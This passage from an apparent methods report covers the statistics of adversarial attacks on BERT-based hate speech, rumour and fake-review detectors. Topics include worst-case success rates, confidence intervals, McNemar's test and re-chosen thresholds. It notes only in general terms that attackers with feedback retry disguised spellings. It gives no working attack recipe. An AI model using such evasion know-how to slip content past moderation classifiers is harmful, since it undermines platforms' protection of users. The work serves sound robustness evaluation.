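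Chai and colleagues report both an average and a worst case, but their worst case is the single attack that works best over all texts. For rumour detection, they ran four attacks on BERT, both alone and with various defences. One defence is their own framework, which has a language model rephrase each text several times and averages the predictions. Another, ARText, combines several models trained on altered texts. The first column of figures averages the four published success rates, and the last is explained below. Both columns are this report's own calculations.

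| Detector | Average success rate | Best single attack | Best attack for each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, undefended | 58% | 75% | 75% to 100% |
| BERT with rephrasing | 22% | 32% | 32% to 88% |
| ARText | 24% | 27% | 27% to 96% |

Rephrasing is slightly better than ARText on average, but ARText is better against the best single attack. Neither figure shows which defence is stronger against an attacker who tries all four attacks on each text. Such an attacker succeeds at least as often as the best single attack, and at most as often as all four success rates added together. The two defences' ranges overlap so much that either could be stronger.

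A researcher can measure the combined effect of several attacks without running any more of them, by recording the outcome for each text and counting a text as missed if at least one attack hid it. This gives a lower score than any single attack unless one attack hides every text that the others do. Adding an attack can lower this score but never raise it, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same attacks.

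The worst-case F1 drop is more realistic when attackers can see whether an attack worked, because they can then try several. For example, someone might post a comment, notice that it disappears and try another spelling. An attacker who gets no feedback has to commit to one version, so the average drop across attacks is a better estimate in that case.

### How much could be chance

Aggarwal and Zesch set aside 10% of the 24,783 Davidson tweets for testing. At 6% prevalence, about 149 of those are hateful. If a classifier catches half of them, its recall on similar tweets could be anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.58 (own arithmetic, with a 95% Wilson interval). The detection loss is measured on only the 75 or so tweets that the classifier caught, so if an attack hides half of them, the margin is about 11 points either way. Chai and colleagues' hate speech test has only 100 texts, about 44 of them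 hateful, so a recall of 0.5 is uncertain by 14 points either way (own arithmetic).

The Wilson interval suits recall because recall is a simple proportion. The interval stays between 0 and 1, and it is still usable when a classifier detects none of 149 hateful tweets, in which case it runs from 0 to 2.5% (own arithmetic).

F1 isn't a simple proportion, so researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate its uncertainty. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes the basic version. One draws a random sample of texts from the test set, with replacement and equal in size to the test set, and computes F1 for that sample. After 1,000 repetitions, one sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 25th and 975th as the ends of a 95% interval. To get an interval for a fall in F1, one keeps each text's clean and attacked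 predictions together, computes both F1 scores in every sample and records the difference.

The share of hateful texts can vary between samples, which changes F1. If the researcher chose the number of hateful texts in advance, she can keep that number constant by drawing from each class separately. *Decoupling Parcellation from Classification* (2026) did this for programs that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. With 81 test cases, 21 of them patients, the intervals for F1 were between 0.10 and 0.49 wide. Many published differences between classifiers are smaller than that.

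Anglin found that the basic bootstrap is unreliable for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1, and a successful attack produces such proportions. If the classifier catches none of the hateful texts, F1 is 0 in every bootstrap sample, so the confidence interval has zero width. She corrects for this by adding one or two invented texts to each cell of the confusion matrix before drawing the samples.

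*Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) gives a method that needs no sampling. F∗ = TP / (TP + FP + FN) is a proportion, so one can calculate a Wilson interval for it and convert both ends with F1 = 2F∗ / (1 + F∗). In the paper's simulations, this method worked better than the older formulas. For the running example, the F1 interval is 0.70 to 0.76 before an attack that hides half of the detections and 0.40 to 0.49 after it (own arithmetic).

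All these methods assume that the texts are independent. If a few people wrote most of the hateful posts, the interval will be too narrow unless the researcher resamples authors instead of posts. In a constructed example by Baygin and colleagues, with 700 measurements from ten people, the interval for accuracy was 0.83 to 0.88 when they treated the measurements as independent and 0.68 to 0.92 when they resampled people. Tests that alter each text in several ways have the same problem, because twelve versions of 149 tweets make 1,788 altered tweets but only 149 different messages.

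### Testing the same texts twice

The clean and attacked scores come from the same texts, so checking whether their separate intervals overlap wastes information. McNemar's test uses the pairing. It ignores every text whose prediction stays the same and compares the number that become missed, L, with the number that become detected, G. If the attack had no net effect, the two should be about equal. The difference is significant at the 5% level if

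(L − G)² / (L + G) > 3.84.

When L + G is small, one calculates the exact probability as for a series of coin tosses.

Suppose an attack lowers the number of detected tweets from 89 to 74 out of 149. If it hid 15 tweets and exposed none, the statistic is 15, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. If it hid 45 and exposed 30, recall falls by the same amount, but the statistic is only 3.0, which is not significant (own arithmetic). The scores before and after the attack are the same in both cases, so a reader can't run the test from published scores without also knowing L and G.

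Aggarwal and Zesch used McNemar's test on their best classifier with a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of comparisons grows. Every obfuscation strategy except alternating capitals had a significant effect. If they corrected for all 72 combinations of strategy and word choice, an attack would have had to hide at least 12 tweets from the classifier, without exposing any it had previously missed, to count as significant (own arithmetic).

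McNemar's test shows whether predictions changed more in one direction than in the other, but one needs the bootstrap to assess how much F1 fell. The test can also show which of two classifiers misses more of the same altered texts, but not whose detection the attack reduced more, since one may have been worse from the start. To compare losses, one can draw bootstrap samples of texts and compute both classifiers' detection losses in each. If the classifiers were tested on different sets, the texts can't be paired, and one has to draw from each set separately.

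If the PETGEN attack in the ROBAD study altered only the fake reviewers' sequences, the F1 drops on Yelp mean that ROBAD detected about 24 fewer of the 1,924 fake reviewers and MDA-Defense about 44 fewer (own arithmetic). Whether chance could explain this gap of 20 depends on how many predictions changed in each direction, but the paper does not report those counts or any confidence intervals.

### Choosing a new threshold after the attack

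The examples so far keep the threshold fixed, but a company that notices an attack might lower it to catch the disguised comments again. As the AUC example showed, this works well only if the attack has left those comments just below the threshold. If a slightly lower threshold recovers all 200 hidden comments in the running example but adds 50 false alarms, F1 rises from 0.444 to 800 / 1,150, or 0.696 (own arithmetic).

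The score at the old threshold shows what gets through before anyone reacts, while the score at a new threshold shows how well the classifier can still separate the classes after the operator has adjusted it. The formula for detection loss works only at the old threshold. In the example, using it at the new threshold would turn the fall from 0.727 to 0.696 into a loss of 7%, although the classifier again catches as many comments as before and the score is lower only because it wrongly flags more comments from ordinary users (own arithmetic).

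A researcher should also choose the threshold on separate validation texts, including altered hateful texts, and then apply it unchanged to the test set. If she instead tries every threshold on the attacked test set and reports the best F1, she is using labels that no operator would have. Even with separate validation texts, the best threshold on one set may not be the best on another. Baygin and colleagues chose a threshold to minimize the cost of errors on 2,000 validation cases, but another of their thresholds had a slightly lower cost on 2,000 test cases.

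The threshold with the best F1 may also be a poor choice for the platform. In the same example, a missed case cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. Of the five thresholds tried, the one chosen for F1 had the highest F1, 0.738, but also the highest cost, because it caught only 78% of the positive cases. A threshold chosen to catch at least 95% had an F1 of only 0.515 but cost about 40% less (own arithmetic).

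A study that chooses a new, lower threshold should also report the false-positive rate at both thresholds, since the new one applies to all comments, not only the disguised ones. It should also say whether the attack was rerun against the new threshold. An attack that stopped once a comment scored below the old threshold will look weak against the new one, but an attacker who knew about the change could have kept altering the comment.
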